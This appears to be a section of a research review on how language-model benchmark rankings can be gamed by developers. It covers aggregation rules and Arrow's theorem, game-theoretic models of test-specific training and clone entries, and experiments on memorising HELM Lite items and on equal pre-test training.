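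A developer could therefore game the ranking without rigging any task. If Y's developer owned the newcomer, a weaker model that loses to Y on every task, entering it would put Y first. Developers can have a similar motive to enter duplicate models in a ranking based on votes.

Changing the formula doesn't remove the problem, as the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. Zhang and Hardt restate his theorem for benchmarks. When there are at least three models, no rule that uses only each task's ranking of the models, not their scores, can meet four desirable conditions at once. The rule should produce a consistent ranking whatever the tasks' rankings are. If every task puts X above Y, the final ranking should too. No single task should always decide the result. The order of X and Y should depend only on how the tasks order those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

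Mean win rate violates independence, whereas pairwise majority satisfies it because adding a model can't change a direct comparison between two others. But pairwise majority doesn't always produce a ranking. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HELM's results for the MMLU subject of formal logic, treating accuracy, speed and brevity as three voters. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Each model loses to one of the others, so none comes first. The paper reports such a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, found by searching through sets of three models and three such measures.

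The theorem does not apply to mean score, which uses the scores themselves. Adding a new model does not change the averages of X and Y. However, mean score treats a point on one task as equal to a point on any other, so a task on which scores vary widely affects the ranking more than one on which all models score about the same.

### Diversity against stability

Arrow's theorem shows that some combination of task rankings will cause trouble, but not how much trouble real suites have. Zhang and Hardt tried to measure it. Their measure of diversity is high when tasks disagree about which models are best. For each model they add up its ranks over all tasks. With *m* tasks and *n* models, and Σ for the sum of the squared differences between the models' totals and the average total, diversity is

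$$W = 1 - \frac{12\,\Sigma}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

*W* is 0 if every task gives the same ranking, which puts the models' totals as far apart as possible. If the rankings disagree completely, all models have about the same total and *W* is close to 1.

Sensitivity is the largest change in the final ranking that they could produce through changes that ought not to matter. For rankings by mean win rate, they took the top fifth of the models and added whichever weaker models changed the order most. For rankings by mean score, where adding models has no effect, they replaced part of a task's answer key with random answers. This pulls every model's score on the task towards the level of guessing. The models should keep their order, but the gaps between them shrink, so the task counts for less in the average.

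Among seven benchmarks that use mean scores, and among eleven that use win rates, the more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. Sensitivity, measured as the share of model pairs that changed places, had a correlation with diversity of 0.96 for mean scores and 0.61 for win rates. None of the real suites had a much better trade-off between diversity and sensitivity than a straight line between two artificial extremes, a benchmark that repeats one task and a benchmark of random scores. The Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and the changes reversed 54% of its model pairs. SuperGLUE, an older suite of similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and the changes reversed 12% of its pairs.

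Breadth dilutes the effect of a rigged task only if the tasks differ. But tasks that differ a lot also tend to rank the models differently, which makes the winner depend more on how the tasks are weighted or which models are compared. This complicates the argument that breadth protects a ranking.

Still, the size of the effect is open to dispute. In the main test of mean scores, Zhang and Hardt allowed about 99% of a task's answers to become random, which nearly deletes the task. Most people would not call that an irrelevant change. In a milder test that left at least half of each answer key intact, the changes reversed 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The evidence on win rates covers eleven benchmarks, but three are versions of HELM and seven come from HEIM, its counterpart for image generators. HEIM covered 26 models, so the top fifth was only about five, and moving two places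 meant crossing half of that group. Both tests also search for the worst case, so they show how far a ranking could move. Ordinary additions to a leaderboard would usually move it less.

### When majority rule works

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues reply that Arrow's theorem requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, and that real benchmarks don't produce them all. If the rankings have enough structure, pairwise majority can satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions.

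One such structure is single-peaked preferences, in which the models can be arranged in a line so that each voter has a favourite point and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of voters, single-peaked rankings cannot produce a cycle. On the MMLU subject of human aging, a later version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest and the original GPT-4 was the most concise. All three rankings fit a line with the original GPT-4 in the middle, so it beats each of the others by two measures to one.

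They tested this on HELM's MMLU data, with 83 sets of models and 42 sets of measures on each of the 57 subjects. Pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. But agreement between the measures explains much of this. Four of the six measures were slightly different ways of marking the same answers right or wrong. Using three of those as voters always gave a consistent ranking, but using one of them plus speed and brevity did so in only 81% of cases. Most of the sets of models also had only three to five members, and the favourable structures became rarer as sets grew. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, only 40 of 80 datasets gave a consistent ranking, although on another 21 one model still beat every other.

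The voters in these tests are measures of performance, not tasks, so the percentages don't carry over directly to a suite such as HELM Lite. The evidence for tasks as voters is more limited but encouraging. Gordienko and colleagues' study of rigging found a clear winner on both MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, with one model beating every other by pairwise majority. An organiser could therefore have a ranking that new models don't disturb, but a developer would only ever have to rig half the tasks to come first.

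*Beyond Arrow* also reports a real case in which adding a weak model reordered stronger ones. On high school world history, the researchers ranked 15 models by their average rank on accuracy, speed and brevity, which gives the same order as mean win rate. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

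### Why HELM changed its rule

When Stanford CRFM released HELM Capabilities in March 2025, it no longer needed win rates to combine scores in different units. Four of the five scenarios already had scores between 0 and 1, and the group rescaled the fifth, a conversation test marked from 1 to 10, which made a plain average possible. The group preferred the average because mean win rate depends on which models are compared and is sensitive to small score differences that reverse the order of two models.

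Mean win rate's sensitivity to small differences also matters for gaming. Suppose a leader scores 0.80 on all ten tasks of a suite, and its only rival scores 0.79 on nine and 0.50 on the tenth. The rival's developer then finds a trick, such as stricter answer formatting, that adds two points on every task. Under mean win rate, the rival rises from 0% to 90% and takes first place. Under mean score, it rises from 0.761 to 0.781 and stays second. Mean win rate is therefore a poor defence against small gains from a weakness that many tasks share, although it works well against a developer who memorises a few test sets.

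Mean score has the opposite weakness, because a large gain on one task can decide first place. In the first HELM Capabilities table, Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 0.679, mainly because of its high score on a test of olympiad mathematics, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed with 0.674. The mean covers five scenarios, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have closed the gap by scoring about 0.025 higher on one of them.

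## Theory of how competing developers respond to a ranking

Gordienko and colleagues' calculation assumes that one developer cheats while every rival's score stays the same. Real rivals respond, and an organiser who foresees their responses can choose rules that make gaming less worthwhile. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, is the natural tool for analysing these responses.

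### An arms race between two developers

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) describes a two-stage game. The organiser of a benchmark first announces how it will test the models. The developers then decide simultaneously how much to spend on training for the test. This spending raises a model's score without improving its underlying quality, which only the developers know. Each developer receives a reward that depends on its rank, minus what it spent.

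The usual way to predict the outcome of a game is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If no equilibrium exists, at least one developer always has a reason to change its spending.

Suppose developer A has a slightly better model than developer B. After *t* units of training for the test, A's model scores 90 − 20/(1 + *t*) and B's scores 88 − 20/(1 + *t*), so the first units raise the score much more than later ones. Each unit costs $1 million, and first place is worth $10 million more than second.

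If neither developer trains for the test, A leads by 70 to 68. B can take first place by buying slightly more than 0.11 units for about $110,000, so B will not stay at zero. A can retake the lead for even less, and the two outbid each other until A has bought about 4.3 units. B would then have to spend more than $10 million to get ahead, so it does better to spend nothing. But then A is wasting its $4.3 million, because it would lead without training for the test. If A cuts its spending to zero, the race starts again, so no pair of budgets is stable.

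Chen and colleagues prove a general version for any number of developers. They assume that a better model always scores higher after the same amount of training, that training has diminishing returns while its cost per unit never falls, and that catching up does not get easier for a weaker model at higher scores. An equilibrium then exists exactly when, for every rank *r* below the first,

$$c(e_r) \ge R_{r-1} - R_r$$

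Here *eᵣ* is the training that the model in rank *r* needs to overtake the one above it, *c*(*eᵣ*) is the cost of that training, and *Rᵣ* is the reward for rank *r*. If overtaking the next model costs at least as much as the higher place is worth at every rank, nobody trains for the test and the ranking matches the models' true quality. If this condition fails at even one rank, there is no equilibrium.

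Chen and colleagues present this as a result about current benchmarks in general, but the theorem is narrower. A benchmark does have an equilibrium if overtaking takes a lot of extra training, or if second place is worth nearly as much as first. That condition probably fails on many leaderboards, though, because models often score so close together that a little more training is enough to overtake. Chen and colleagues mention both benchmarks that current models have nearly solved and new ones on which every model does badly. The proof also covers only developers who choose a definite amount of training, and leaves open whether there is an equilibrium in which they choose at random.

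By this reasoning, a broad suite discourages gaming if it makes overtaking a competitor take more resources than the higher place is worth. But first place is also worth more on a suite that people trust more, which encourages gaming.

### Training every model before the test

Chen and colleagues analyse a remedy called tune-before-test, in which the organiser trains every model for the test on the same data before scoring it. Researchers had already tried this with real models. In the example, it moves both models to the flat part of their curves.

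| Units of training given to both models | A's score | B's score | Extra units B needs to overtake | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 68 | 0.11 | No |
| 4 | 86 | 84 | 5 | No |
| 6 | 87.1 | 85.1 | 16.3 | Yes |

Developer A leads by two points in every row. But after six units of shared training, B would have to spend $16.3 million to win $10 million, so it doesn't try to overtake A. Chen and colleagues prove that more shared training never makes overtaking cheaper. Once the condition holds, no developer trains for the test in the only equilibrium.

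To estimate the size of the effect, they trained Qwen2.5 language models of several sizes on Winogrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, and fitted a curve to each model's results. Without shared training, 18 more steps would be enough to change the ranking, but if every model were first trained for 3,000 steps, it would take 384,668. The larger number is calculated from the fitted curves, so its exact value means little, though it is plausible that shared training makes the ranking harder to change.

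Tune-before-test requires the organiser to pay for the training and to have a way to train models that companies often keep on their own servers. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the protocol may partly measure how well a model adapts to new training, which matters little to someone who will use the model as it is. They leave noisy scores and uncertainty about rivals to future work.

### Hiding which tasks count

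Tune-before-test takes the choice of tasks as given. An organiser may care about hundreds of tasks but have tests for only a few dozen. Truong, Wang and colleagues study this problem with a single developer in *Strategic Evaluation*. They assume that training for a task really does make the model better at it, so the danger is that the developer neglects the tasks that have no tests.

If the organiser publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer trains for that list. Truong and colleagues prove that no way of scoring a fixed list can guarantee the best result for society, because a task missing from the list may matter a great deal. They give HELM as an example of such a list.

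Their alternative is to keep the list secret and score the finished model on one task drawn from it at random. The developer then prepares for every task it thinks might come up. Suppose society cares equally about maths, coding, law and Swahili, but the organiser has tests only for maths and coding. If the developer thinks all four tests exist, it will work on all four, as society wants. If it guesses that only the maths and coding tests exist, it will ignore law and Swahili, just as it would with a published list.

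Secrecy helps here because the developer overestimates what the organiser can test. Drawing tasks at random from a published list would not have this effect, since the developer would know that law is never tested.

Truong and colleagues put a limit on how much society can lose under the secret draw:

$$\text{loss} \le 4Bd$$

*B* is the largest difference in score that two models can have on any task. The distance *d*, between 0 and 1, is the share of its expectations that the developer has placed on the wrong tasks, judged by how much each task really matters. The loss can never exceed *B* anyway, so the guarantee is informative only when *d* is below a quarter. In the example above, a developer who expects only maths and coding has a *d* of one half, so the guarantee does not limit the loss any further.

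A ranking based on one task would also be very noisy. An organiser would rather test several tasks and repeat the exercise, but every round shows the developer more of the list. Suppose the developer's expectations are right at the start, there are *M* tasks in the world, and the organiser reveals *k* of them per round. After *t* rounds, the limit on the loss is

$$4B\,\frac{kt}{kt+M}$$

With 400 tasks, this guarantee lasts 33 rounds if the organiser reveals four tasks a round, but only four rounds if it reveals 32.

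Drawing new tasks from the same list doesn't prevent this, because the developer is learning which kinds of task are on it. The organiser has to keep adding kinds it had missed, for instance by following up users' complaints. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks built from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. At first the organiser knew only tasks that used four of eight underlying skills. The loss kept growing if the organiser added nothing, and it grew faster when the organiser revealed more tasks per round. With additions, the loss rose for a while and then fell.

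Revealing many tasks and adding few was the worst combination. Truong and colleagues think many benchmarks today do this, and note that HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. They also concede that private benchmarks are harder for outsiders to check, and that nobody can reliably measure what a developer believes about them.

### A broad suite with the wrong weights

Even a suite that covers every ability can misdirect developers if it weights those abilities differently than users do. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) explored such effects in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* by simulating a market over 40 months, with six AI companies, 13 benchmarks, 51 customer groups, investors, a regulator and a news outlet. Language models made the strategic decisions for the companies, investors and regulator in some runs, and fixed rules made them in others.

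The table compares the average weight of each ability in the full suite with its importance to customers at the start of a run.

| Ability | Weight in the suite | Importance to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 26% | 18% |
| Coding | 18% | 13% |
| Knowledge | 16% | 18% |
| Safety | 15% | 16% |
| Communication | 17% | 27% |
| Acting as an agent | 9% | 9% |

A company that follows the scores will put too much effort into reasoning and coding and too little into communication. As more businesses join the market, the importance of safety rises to about 22%, while its weight in the suite stays at 15%. Adding benchmarks helps only if they test what the suite underweights, and another mathematics test would worsen the imbalance.

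This illustrates a danger but does not test whether it is real. Dave and colleagues chose the weights in both columns themselves, using surveys to inform those for the customers' needs. They also made the companies base 80% of their research direction on the benchmarks, so the misdirected effort follows largely from the set-up.

They also compared a market with only public benchmarks to one with only private benchmarks, whose hidden items tested a somewhat different mix of abilities. In the runs with language models, making the benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on ten benchmarks and widened it on three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The clinical benchmark mostly tests knowledge, but its private version gave more credit for reasoning. The companies had developed reasoning because the rest of the suite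 rewarded it, so their clinical scores rose without any benefit to their customers.

In the simulated runs with fixed rules, secrecy hardly changed what developers built, although Truong and colleagues' theory suggests it should. Between 93% and 96% of the change in the gap came from the different scoring, and the companies' abilities stayed nearly the same. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the companies in those runs could not tell a private benchmark from a public one. Dave and colleagues offer their results as hypotheses for others to test on real leaderboards.

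### Whether rivals build similar models

Companies that chase the same ranking might end up with similar models. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) analyses developers who divide their spending among several abilities to win as many comparisons as possible. The result depends largely on whether the developers find the same abilities easy to improve.

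In one example, two developers compete on two equally weighted abilities, such as coding and writing. A developer who invests *x* units in an ability reaches the level *a* log(1 + *x*), where *a* measures how good the developer is at improving that ability. The Bradley–Terry formula converts differences in level into chances of winning. Each unit of investment costs one eighteenth of the value of a guaranteed win.

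Suppose the first developer has an *a* of 1 for coding and ¼ for writing, and the second has the reverse. In equilibrium, each invests one unit in its strong subject and nothing in the other. Each wins two thirds of the comparisons in its strong subject and one third in its rival's, so they tie overall with very different models. The first developer has no reason to invest in writing, because a small investment there would return only half its cost.

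If both developers instead have an *a* of 1 for both subjects, the same formulas give an equilibrium in which each invests 1.25 units in coding and 1.25 in writing. They tie again, but their models are now identical and each has invested two and a half times as much as before.

Developers with different strengths can end up with similar models. Raman and colleagues found a case in which two developers turned investment into abilities in very different ways, yet reached almost the same mix of abilities because that mix was best for both. The aggregation rule can also affect how similar the models are. They cite a result by Kate Donahue and Manish Raghavan that ranking by ordinary win rate can encourage developers to build similar models, while some weighted versions encourage them to specialise.

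Raman and colleagues then examined Arena's ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the average gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%. Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. A gap ten points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next major release.

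The developers nevertheless kept some distinct strengths. Models from Google and Meta, for example, did relatively well in creative writing and relatively badly in coding and mathematics. Across all pairs of developers, the profiles were about as similar as random shuffling of the results would make them.

That comparison would not reveal whether every company had learned the same way to please voters. Arena's scores have no fixed zero, so Raman and colleagues subtracted each category's average before comparing developers, which removes whatever all developers have in common. The size of the remaining differences is a better sign of convergence. It grew at first and then shrank. The researchers do not claim that the leaderboard caused any of these changes, and companies could also have caught up by copying each other's methods.

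### Entering copies of the same model

A developer can also rise in a vote-based ranking without improving its models. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses clones, which are identical or nearly identical copies of a model entered as different models. Unlike private variants, all the copies appear in the public ranking. But each copy collects its own votes, so a developer who cares only about its best-placed model benefits from the same selection bias. Singh and colleagues found that two identical models ranked several places apart on Chatbot Arena.

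With *n* equally good developers and one model each, every developer has a 1/*n* chance of first place. If one of them enters *k* copies, its chance becomes

$$\frac{k}{k+n-1}$$

For ten developers and five copies, that is 5/14, or 36%, compared with 10% for a single entry.

A clone also gives every other model a new opponent, which may help or hurt the clone's developer. Hays and colleagues prove that this effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes. In that case, a developer with a real but uncertain chance of first place gains by entering another copy. The proof assumes that people vote exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, so the problem comes from the limited number of votes and would exist even if voters' tastes were perfectly consistent.

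Hays and colleagues estimated the gain by treating Arena's published scores on 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths and simulating new votes. In the rankings for coding, expert prompts and longer conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, a single extra copy lifted some models by about eight places on average. Gains were much smaller on the main text ranking, which had more votes. The top models gained almost nothing, partly because they had few places left to climb. Clones are therefore most useful to a developer whose model is in the crowded middle of a ranking with few votes.

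Hays and colleagues propose You-Rank-We-Rank, a ranking method that resists clones. Each developer must rank its own models, and no model may score higher than one its developer placed above it. Suppose two copies of a model with a true strength of 1500 get scores of 1493 and 1507 from the votes. The developer's best score is 1507 if it placed the higher-scoring copy first, but if it placed the other copy first, the rule lowers both scores to 1493. Because the copies are identical, the developer can't predict which will score higher, so its best score averages 1500, as it would with one copy. Under the present method, its best score would be 1507.

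In the simulations, this method removed nearly all of the gain, although a few models still rose by up to two places. It also made the overall ranking more accurate, except when the developers' rankings of their own models were very poor.

The method has two weaknesses. First, a developer may have a reason to rank its models dishonestly. For example, it may want to protect a freely downloadable model, which competes in a separate category, from an unlucky score for its flagship. Second, models join a live leaderboard one after another, so a developer could enter a copy, see its score, rank a new copy above it and repeat this until one got a lucky score. Hays and colleagues leave the second problem to future work.

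### Incentives and amounts

These models can show which way a rule pushes developers, but not how much gaming occurs. The amount depends on figures that outsiders rarely have, such as the value of a higher rank or the cost of gaining a few more points. In the example of A and B, the arms race disappears if first place is worth $100,000 instead of $10 million, because overtaking costs B about $110,000. Developers may also avoid gaming for reasons that most of these models omit, such as fear of being caught.

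## Experiments with models trained for the tests of a suite

Researchers have deliberately gamed suites by training some models on the test items and others only on similar questions.

### Memorising HELM Lite's answers

The network that Hasan and colleagues trained on HELM Lite's public test items was one of six from the older BART, T5 and GPT-2 families. The six ranged in size from 23 million to 220 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers repeated the items up to 100 times so that the networks would memorise them.

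In the first set of runs, each network trained on one scenario. A BART network with 69 million parameters scored 89.7% on MMLU, compared with 80.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leaderboard's best model. The BART network scored below 3% on each of the other nine scenarios, so its mean over the suite was under 12%. A broad suite is therefore a good defence against a bad model that has memorised one test.

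In the second set, Hasan and colleagues trained each network on nine scenarios and withheld the tenth. The table shows the run in which the 69-million-parameter network did not train on OpenBookQA, the test of elementary science. The middle column gives the best score of any model on the leaderboard in May 2025.

| Scenario | Best leaderboard score (%) | BART, 69 million parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
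| MMLU | 80.9 | 88.5 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 86.3 | 86.5 |
| LegalBench | 75.7 | 99.5 |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 80.4 | 97.8 |
| Translation | 26.2 | 73.8 |
| GSM8K | 95.6 | 98.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Search questions, open-book | 82.9 | 99.4 |
| Search questions, closed-book | 50.2 | 99.8 |
| OpenBookQA (withheld) | 97.2 | 0.0 |
| **Mean** | **76.7** | **83.7** |

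Hasan and colleagues don't report the means, but they matter most for judging a suite. The 76.7 is the mean of the ten best scores, which are held by five different models, so no real model on the leaderboard could have averaged more. The network's mean is seven points higher, even though it scored zero on a tenth of the suite. It would have come first if the leaderboard had ranked models by mean score, and so would the 23-million-parameter network, with a mean of 81.9.

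Much of the gain from memorising answers comes from translation and closed-book questions. Models that have not memorised the answers score low on these two scenarios, so memorising adds 47.6 and 49.6 points respectively. Together these gains offset the whole loss on OpenBookQA.

The outcome is less certain on HELM Lite, which ranks by mean win rate. The network would win every comparison on nine scenarios and lose every one on the tenth, OpenBookQA, for a mean win rate of 90%. A rival that came second on all nine and first on OpenBookQA would overtake it in any table of more than ten models. This fits the finding of Gordienko and colleagues that mean win rate usually requires a developer to rig more tasks. But a leaderboard with five different winners may not have a rival that consistent.

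So the withheld scenario exposes the cheating only to someone who looks at its score separately, because a score of zero on it is not visible in the mean. Nobody would believe that a model can solve 98% of GSM8K's problems but answer no elementary science questions correctly.

Hasan and colleagues tested only tiny networks on ten scenarios, and they leave open whether their results extend to larger models and the full HELM suite. Cheating would be harder to detect in practice, because a developer would start from a capable model, which would get a respectable score even on the withheld scenario. The organiser would then see a model that did somewhat worse on one test than on the other nine, which often happens with models that were not trained for the tests.

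The experiment also lacks a useful control, because Hasan and colleagues did not test the networks on new questions from the scenarios used in training, such as new GSM8K problems. Memorisation is still by far the most likely explanation, because nobody expects a network of this size to solve competition mathematics.

### What carries over to a withheld scenario

Hasan and colleagues repeated the second experiment, withholding each of the ten scenarios from training in turn. The table gives three networks' scores on each withheld scenario.

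| Withheld scenario | BART, 69 million (%) | BART, 139 million (%) | T5, 220 million (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 8.8 | 0.4 | 23.4 |
| MedQA | 0.4 | 21.5 | 20.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.2 |
| LegalBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Translation | 2.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| GSM8K | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| MATH | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Search questions, open-book | 9.6 | 68.2 | 75.8 |
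| Search questions, closed-book | 14.9 | 71.4 | 77.8 |

The open-book and closed-book tests in the last two rows draw on the same collection of search questions, so a network that memorised one had seen much of the other. Four of the five BART and T5 networks scored above 70% on the closed-book test without training on it, while the best legitimate score was 50.2%. Keeping a test private therefore does little to prevent gaming if a very similar test is public.

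MMLU, MedQA and OpenBookQA are multiple-choice exams with four options, so guessing should earn about 25%. T5's scores of 21% to 23% are close to that. A score of zero is far below it and probably reflects a failure to answer in the required form more than a lack of knowledge.

One result contradicts the pattern. Hasan and colleagues list GPT-2 at 96.7% on translation in a run where they had withheld that task, while no other network got above 16%. This is probably a mistake in the table, because six of GPT-2's other nine scores in that run match those of the largest T5 network to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely for two different networks.

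The conclusions such an experiment can support depend on how closely the withheld task resembles the training tasks. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that learn from practice on business tasks, puts five training tasks and five withheld tasks in each of its 24 groups and specifies in advance what should carry over from one set to the other. If the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure directly, an agent that improves may only be reusing a template. A lack of improvement isn't evidence that the agent can't learn if the training and withheld tasks have nothing in common. HELM Lite's search questions are close to the first case, and LegalBench may be close to the second.

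### Practising the type of question

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much training on the test task affects comparisons between models. They are concerned that some developers do much more of this training than others, which makes those developers' models look better than rivals that would do just as well if trained the same way. They do not consider the practice misconduct.

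Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues collected 56 base models, which are language models not yet turned into chat assistants. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and anyone could download them. The researchers split them into models from before and after November 2023, because around then developers began to mention in their reports that the main training data included exam-style questions or instructions.

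Newer models also tend to use more computing power, so a fair comparison has to allow for that. The researchers fitted this formula to the scores:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \text{noise}$$

*A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is the computing power used to train it, and *r* is the accuracy of random guessing. Below the threshold *cₑ*, more computing power does not raise accuracy. Above it, accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of *C*, at a rate set by α. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older ones trained with the same computing power.

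The newer models led the older ones by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave all 56 models the same extra training. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the lead almost disappeared.

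This comparison alone can't establish the cause, since newer models differ from older ones in many ways. So the researchers took only the older models and gave one copy of each the extra training while leaving another copy unchanged. This produced a gap much like the one between older and newer models. When they then trained both copies further on the same material, that gap vanished too.

| Comparison | MMLU gap at first | MMLU gap after equal training | GSM8K gap at first | GSM8K gap after equal training |
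|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models against older ones | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice against the same models without | 8.6 | 0.6 | 22.3 | 0.6 |

All figures are in percentage points. The figures after equal training give the size of the gap without its sign, and that gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

Another check used a classifier to tell newer models from older ones by their computing power and GSM8K score. It was right 74% of the time, but only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, when the older models had first been trained for the test.

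The second row of the table reports a true experiment, which shows that training for a test can produce a lead of this size. The evidence in the first row is less conclusive. A more flexible version of the analysis estimated the newer models' remaining lead on GSM8K at zero, with a standard error of 3.2 points, so a real lead of up to about six points is compatible with the data.

A lead that disappears when every model gets the same training may still have reflected real skill. A model trained on 600,000 mathematics problems may be better at mathematics, and a customer who needs sums done has no reason to care how it learned. Equal training removes that advantage as well as any that exists only on the test. The result shows that other developers could easily have given their models the same skill, but it doesn't show that the skill was fake.

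### Why removing leaked items does not help

For multiple-choice exams, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have better evidence that newer models' lead did not reflect greater ability. They tested models on two more benchmarks, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday scene). These are usually scored by measuring how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it the list of options. Newer models had no significant lead under this scoring. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple-choice items with lettered options, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag.

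If newer models had memorised the answers, they should have scored higher in both formats. The reverse test, which removed the lettered options from MMLU, gave a matching result, with the newer models' lead shrinking from 6.8 points to less than one. The newer models had apparently become better at answering multiple-choice questions without much improvement in the knowledge being tested.

Organisers usually respond to suspicious scores by looking for leaked items and replacing them. Hugging Face did this in June 2024, when it rebuilt its Open LLM Leaderboard. It chose GPQA partly because the test's owners restrict access to the questions, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, partly because it was new. Newer models still led by 1.4 points on GPQA and 1.5 on MuSR. Few models did well on either test, so leads of this size amount to 14.5% and 12.1% of the distance between the best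 and worst model, compared with 15.3% on MMLU. After equal training, the lead fell to 0.2 points on GPQA and to zero on MuSR.

The remedy did not work everywhere. On MMLU-Pro the lead fell only from 3.6 points to 2.4, and on the hardest MATH problems from 1.6 to 1.3. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that their practice material was a poor match. Most practice questions had four options, whereas MMLU-Pro has ten. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options and repeated the experiment, the lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. That supports their explanation, though it doesn't rule out that the newer models really were a little better.

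In a suite, the multiple-choice format is a shared weakness. The same 100,000 practice questions raised older models' scores on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, though none of the questions came from the test sets. At least three of HELM Lite's ten scenarios are multiple-choice exams. If practice added 8.6 points to each, as it did on MMLU in the experiment, the suite's mean score would rise by 2.6 points. Models that had already had this practice would gain much less, and by 2024 most new models probably had.

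The study also helps explain why Hasan and colleagues saw so little carry over from one exam to another. Without practice, the older models needed about 6.9 billion parameters, the size of Pythia 6.9B, to start beating guessing on MMLU. After 64,000 practice questions, a model with 410 million parameters could do it, but all of Hasan and colleagues' networks were smaller than that model. In a larger model, training on some exams would probably raise the score on a withheld one, so the organiser would see a smaller drop.

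### Equal training before every test

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that organisers should stop trying to prevent training for the test and give every model the same amount of it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this on a much wider set of tests in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 24 benchmarks and 61 models from six families. They trained a separate version of each model for each benchmark, using training questions that were separate from the test items, and then tested each of the 1,464 versions on the benchmark it was trained for.

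They wanted to know whether different benchmarks would rank the models in the same order. Their measure is Kendall's τ. For two rankings of the same models, take every pair of models and count how many pairs both rankings put in the same order and how many they put in opposite orders. Then

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the models as released, it averaged 0.52 over all pairs of benchmarks, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs. After equal training, the average was 0.76, or agreement on 88%, and the correlation rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Showing each model five worked examples in the prompt, which takes much less computation than training, raised the average only to 0.61.

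Before the models received equal training, benchmarks on the same subject disagreed nearly as much as the rest. Equal training raised the τ between the two mathematics tests from 0.55 to 0.84. Much of the disagreement between tests therefore seems to come from how well each model had been trained for each one. Zhang and Hardt found a trade-off between a suite's diversity and its stability, but some of that diversity may reflect uneven training rather than different abilities.

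However, the headline figure overstates how well the method works, because the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters and almost any test will rank a very large model above a very small one. Among models of similar size, the agreement was much lower.

| Models compared | τ as released | τ after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Under 1 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.65 |
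| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |

A τ of 0.28 means that two benchmarks rank 64% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. People need leaderboards to tell apart models of similar strength, and for these models equal training reduced the disagreement between benchmarks but left most of it in place. Some of the remaining disagreement may be noise, since close competitors are hard to separate with any test.

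Zhang and colleagues' choice of benchmarks may also have affected the result. They dropped five on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with training, and the method was least likely to work on those tests. They dropped another because its ranking of the released models ran opposite to almost all the others, which they attributed to its unusual prompt. That exclusion made the agreement before training look better, so it biased the comparison against their conclusion.

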